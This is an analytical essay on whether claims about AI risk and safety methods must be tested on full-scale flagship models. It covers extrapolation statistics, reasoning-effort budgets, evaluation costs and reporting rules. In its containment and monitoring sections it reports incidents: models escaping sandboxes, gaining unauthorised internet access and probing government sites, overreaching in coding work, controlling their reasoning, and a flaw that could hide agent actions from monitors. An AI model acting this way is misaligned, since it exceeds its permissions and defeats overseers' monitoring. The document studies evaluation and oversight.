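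Developers shouldn't carry exact rates from a small model over into a flagship's report, even when the trend looks favourable. A low sycophancy score for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is weak evidence of how a flagship will answer a patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis. The developer can reuse the small model's test questions, but it needs to run them on the flagship.

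## Should claims about scaling be tested at full scale?

A developer might claim that its flagship can't carry out a certain attack, that a safety method will keep working as models grow, or that some risk doesn't increase with size. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a test on the largest model matters more for some than for others.

### What each claim needs

To say that a model lacks a capability is to make a claim about the best it can do. One success disproves the claim, while failures support it only gradually. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model ten attempts at a simulated network attack called Doing Life. OpenAI reports that Sol never finished it but reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at the 95% level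 is

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

or about 26% for ten attempts. An attacker with a 26% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 95% of the time. Ten failures, three of them close to the end, are therefore weak evidence that Sol can't do the attack. To rule out a capability, a developer needs many attempts by the model in its strongest form, or failures by a stronger model, which is how OpenAI cleared Terra and Luna of the Critical level in cybersecurity.

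A claim that a method will keep working as models grow covers models that don't exist yet, so no test can settle it directly. The best available evidence is that the method works equally well on models of different sizes, together with an explanation of why it works that should still apply to larger ones. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well if the model can control that reasoning. In July 2026, Sol followed instructions about its reasoning 1.3% of the time when that reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Two months later, OpenAI reported 60.9% for Astra. Extending the July trend would have given a far lower figure, though the two cards don't show the exact size of the jump, because the length of the reasoning strongly affects the score and may have differed.

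A test that finds no increase in risk with model size may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a small model and a large one each misbehave in 10 of 500 runs, a rate of 2%. The 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±1.7 percentage points, so the large model's true rate could be nearly twice the small one's. Ruling out a rise of half a percentage point would take about 6,000 runs on each model. The developer should decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then run enough tests to detect it. The tests must include the largest model, because some trends in safety studies reverse as models grow.

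### Three curves through the same points

A reasonable forecast can be far off. In an invented example, a developer trains three models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and they score 5%, 10% and 20% on a test of some dangerous skill. The developer plans a flagship with 10²⁶ FLOP and would add safeguards if it scored above 50%.

One forecaster fits a straight line, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 7.5 points. Another notices that the score has doubled each time and expects it to keep doubling. The third fits a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off below 100%. This curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily:

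$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a+b\log_{10}C,$$

where *s* is the score, *C* is training compute and *b* comes out at about 0.78.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Straight line | Logistic curve | Doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²² | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 10²³ | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 10²⁴ | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 10²⁵ | Not tested | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| 10²⁶ | Not tested | 34% | 54% | 80% |

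The straight line fits worst, but it never misses by more than 1.7 points. On a test with 100 questions, the standard error of a 10% score is 3 points, so the three small runs can't rule out any of the curves. Yet the straight line puts the flagship well below the threshold, the logistic curve puts it slightly above, and the doubling curve puts it far above. The score can't keep doubling forever, since it would reach 160% at 10²⁷ FLOP, but the data don't indicate that doubling will stop before 10²⁶ FLOP.

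A fourth model at 10²⁵ FLOP would help. If it scored 40%, the straight line would look very unlikely. Telling 40% from 35% is harder, because the test would need about 400 questions for that gap to be twice the standard error. Training the fourth model would also take a tenth of the compute used to train the flagship.

Real forecasters can do better than this by using more models and giving partial credit for incomplete answers. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability shows that careful extrapolation sometimes works. But forecasters may also do worse, because the example assumes that one of three simple curves is right, and studies of test scores have found many tasks that follow no simple curve.

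### What counts as full scale

A full-scale test uses the final version of the largest model a claim covers, at the highest reasoning effort and with realistic tools. The definition includes reasoning effort because, like size, it affects what a model can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect by running frontier models with a wide range of token limits. About 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking exercises became solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier's estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14. METR usually uses a less strict 50% standard.

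AISI's explanation is that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a reader may mistake a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability. The limit also distorts trends, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that progress looked about 60% faster with the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

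For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores against reasoning effort instead of giving one number. On ExploitGym, it showed the rate of working exploits against the number of tokens used, with time limits of two and six hours. If a curve is still rising where the test stops, readers can see that the final score is only a lower bound. Curves also make comparisons fairer. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 computer-science research tasks and found that the leading agent changed with the spending limit per run.

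More effort doesn't always help, however. AISI saw no gain from a larger budget on HealthBench, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check code by running it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A developer that wants to know a model's limits should therefore try several settings and report the best result, without assuming the highest setting will produce it.

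In its safety tests of the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured behaviour only at the lowest effort setting, though it did not limit capability tests to that setting. The update also gave paying users a slider for choosing the effort, and the behaviour scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves at higher settings. A test at the lowest setting could entirely miss a problem like Sol's overreaching in coding work, which OpenAI linked partly to the highest effort settings.

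The developer could run the behaviour tests at the lowest and highest effort settings to see whether effort matters, then test the settings in between only where the results differ. To estimate average behaviour, it could use a realistic mix of settings, as OpenAI already does when it replays past conversations with a new model.

Realistic tools are the hardest part to provide. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, it couldn't let Sol act on real systems, so it used another model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI then had a judge model pick the real record from pairs of real and imitated ones. The judge chose the imitation 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The imitations were good but imperfect, and a model under test might detect the same differences the judge did.

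Even a full-scale test covers only some situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, warned that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that adding tools and other agents makes results vary more. A realistic test therefore needs more repeated runs than a simple quiz and costs more.

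### Forecasts have to come first

The most obvious objection to requiring full-scale tests is that they come too late for some decisions. A developer has to choose its security and monitoring before it trains a flagship, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. Harm can also occur before there is a final version to test. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) traced the company's August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

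Developers therefore need forecasts, but they can be more cautious when planning with a forecast than when publishing one as a claim. In the invented example, a developer could prepare for a score of 80%, at the risk of wasting some money if the flagship scored 34%. If it published the 34% forecast as evidence of safety and the flagship scored 80%, the model could help people do something dangerous. Once the flagship exists, the developer can test it and has little reason to publish a forecast instead.

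Developers have much less to extrapolate if they test the flagship during training, for example after a tenth of it. However, a partly trained model may lack skills that appear only in the last stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### What full-scale tests cost

Cost is a serious objection to full-scale testing for anyone outside the large companies. *EarlyEval* (2026) collected prices for running models on software tasks and found that one pass through a single benchmark could cost more than $2,200. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench at about $9,500. That benchmark requires the agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine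 benchmarks once. Running these tests eight times, enough to see how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

The tasks that reveal a model's limits also tend to cost the most. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports spending $125,606 to run nine models on 341 tasks that required translating advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved took up 52% of the money, averaging about $58 per run, compared with about $31 for the other tasks. A tester on a tight budget would be tempted to drop the hard tasks, but a finding that a model lacks some ability depends on them.

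Older tests, which used fixed sets of questions, were much easier to shorten than tests of agents. Researchers could rank models with a hundredth of the computation because a few questions accounted for most of the differences. For agents, the savings are only about two- to threefold, since even one task can take hours. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting whether a run will succeed before it finishes, and AISI is working on ways to estimate high-budget results from lower-budget runs. Both could save a lot of money, but predictions about a new model may fail for the same reasons as any other extrapolation, so testers would still need to let some runs finish, especially on the hardest tasks.

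*The Price of Progress* (2025) describes the newer agent tests as too expensive for most academic groups and attributes the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis to this cost. If only wealthy companies can afford to check a claim, most claims will go unchecked. Requiring a full-scale test for every paper on scaling would also end much useful research, like the poisoning experiments.

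The same argument is weak when a developer makes it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. Even the $320,000 programme, which covers nine models, would cost less than 1% of that. Delay may cost a developer more than computation does, since days of testing can hold up a launch. The developer can reduce the delay by building the tests and the secure environment while the model is still training.

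It also makes sense to pay for expensive, high-effort tests of today's flagship early, because they give some warning of what cheaper models could do later. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, but expects the price of running any given capability to fall soon after a model first reaches it. Many more people may be able to afford an attack next year that takes $10,000 of computation this year.

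### When the test does the harm

Full-scale tests combine the most capable models with the most realistic tools, so they can go badly wrong. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) presents it as a sign that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge before release. NPR reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers hadn't expected.

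The disruption went beyond the tests. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to Heath. It paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was its second pause in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its new defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

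Testing small models carries less risk of such incidents because they are less likely to escape, but a sandbox that holds a small model may not hold a larger one. The claim that containment works is therefore itself a claim about scaling. OpenAI tests its sandbox with its strongest models for this reason, though the result applies only to those models and the attacks they try. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

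OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, added several layers of isolation and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These precautions make testing less realistic, so a contained test may well understate what a model can do outside. This is one possible reason Irregular's results for Astra were weaker than OpenAI's.

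A developer can make a sandboxed test more realistic by installing the official version of a browser on an isolated machine, supplying saved web pages and letting the model work there for days. It can then allow more access in steps if monitoring finds no attempts to break the rules. If the developer still can't test some ability safely, it should apply safeguards as though the model had that ability. The incidents are a good reason to postpone a full-scale test until containment is ready, but not to release a model without one, because its first users would then be running the test on real systems.

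### Rules short of a full-scale test

The easiest rule to follow is to limit each claim to the range that the researchers tested. AISI proposes this for test-time compute, arguing that nobody can interpret an agent's score without knowing its compute budget. The same rule would work for model size. A paper could report that a risk didn't increase between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters and make no claim about flagships. Academics could follow this rule with no extra work, and it would stop a common kind of exaggeration. But it would make reporting more honest without showing whether a flagship is safe, so it doesn't replace testing the flagship.

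Another rule is to publish a forecast before the large training run and score it afterwards. OpenAI did part of this with its coding predictions for GPT-4. Reuel and colleagues also include preregistration in their framework for reporting evaluations, which they based on a review of 52 papers. A developer could state the probability *p* that its flagship will pass a threshold, then calculate

$$(p-o)^2,$$

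where *o* is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% earns a penalty of 0.09 if the model passes and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. One score could easily be luck, but after ten releases readers would know whether to trust the developer's forecasts.

The GPT-5.6 card reports OpenAI's forecasts of how often Sol would break various policies. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. It did confirm that replaying conversations with GPT-5.5 roughly reproduced that model's real behaviour, with a typical error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This shows that the simulation is fairly realistic for a model already in use, but predicting a new model's behaviour is harder. To check a forecast fairly, a developer has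 to keep the old procedure running until it has scored the result.

A stricter rule is to hold out the largest model. Researchers fit a trend to the smaller models, fix the formula, and only then test whether the largest one follows it. Several scaling studies already do something similar, including Lourie and colleagues' work on loss and Wu and Wei's on safety probes. For a safety method, a successful prediction would be much better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data.

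A correct prediction of the held-out result would still support only a modest extension of the trend. A formula that predicts results for a model eight times larger may fail for one a hundred times larger, and researchers who look at the held-out result before choosing their formula learn very little from the test. The rule also requires one full test of the largest model, so it saves money only if the developer later uses the trend to reduce testing on models within the same range.

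Most outsiders can apply these rules to flagships only if a developer gives them access. Charnock and colleagues proposed levels of access for this purpose. They also recommended keeping older models available after newer ones replace them, so that outsiders can repeat a test. This would help anyone scoring an old forecast. Without special access, limits on how fast a customer can send requests may leave testers with samples too small to support a conclusion. Axios found that even testers with early access often shared one limited connection.

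Independent evaluators also need funding, not just access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled how to fund them. Developers could simply pay evaluators directly, but that would give evaluators a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. A shared fund would weaken that incentive if no single company could withdraw support from a particular evaluator.

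Developers could publish the records of their own full-scale runs, which would help even those who never get access. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that testers release complete logs in a common format, because different groups now pay for the same tests. A university that couldn't spend $320,000 on new runs could still read the existing logs, look for cheating or faulty scoring, and check whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. The developer would have to remove dangerous details first, and readers would have to trust that it hadn't left out inconvenient runs, unless an outside evaluator with access compared the published logs with the full set.
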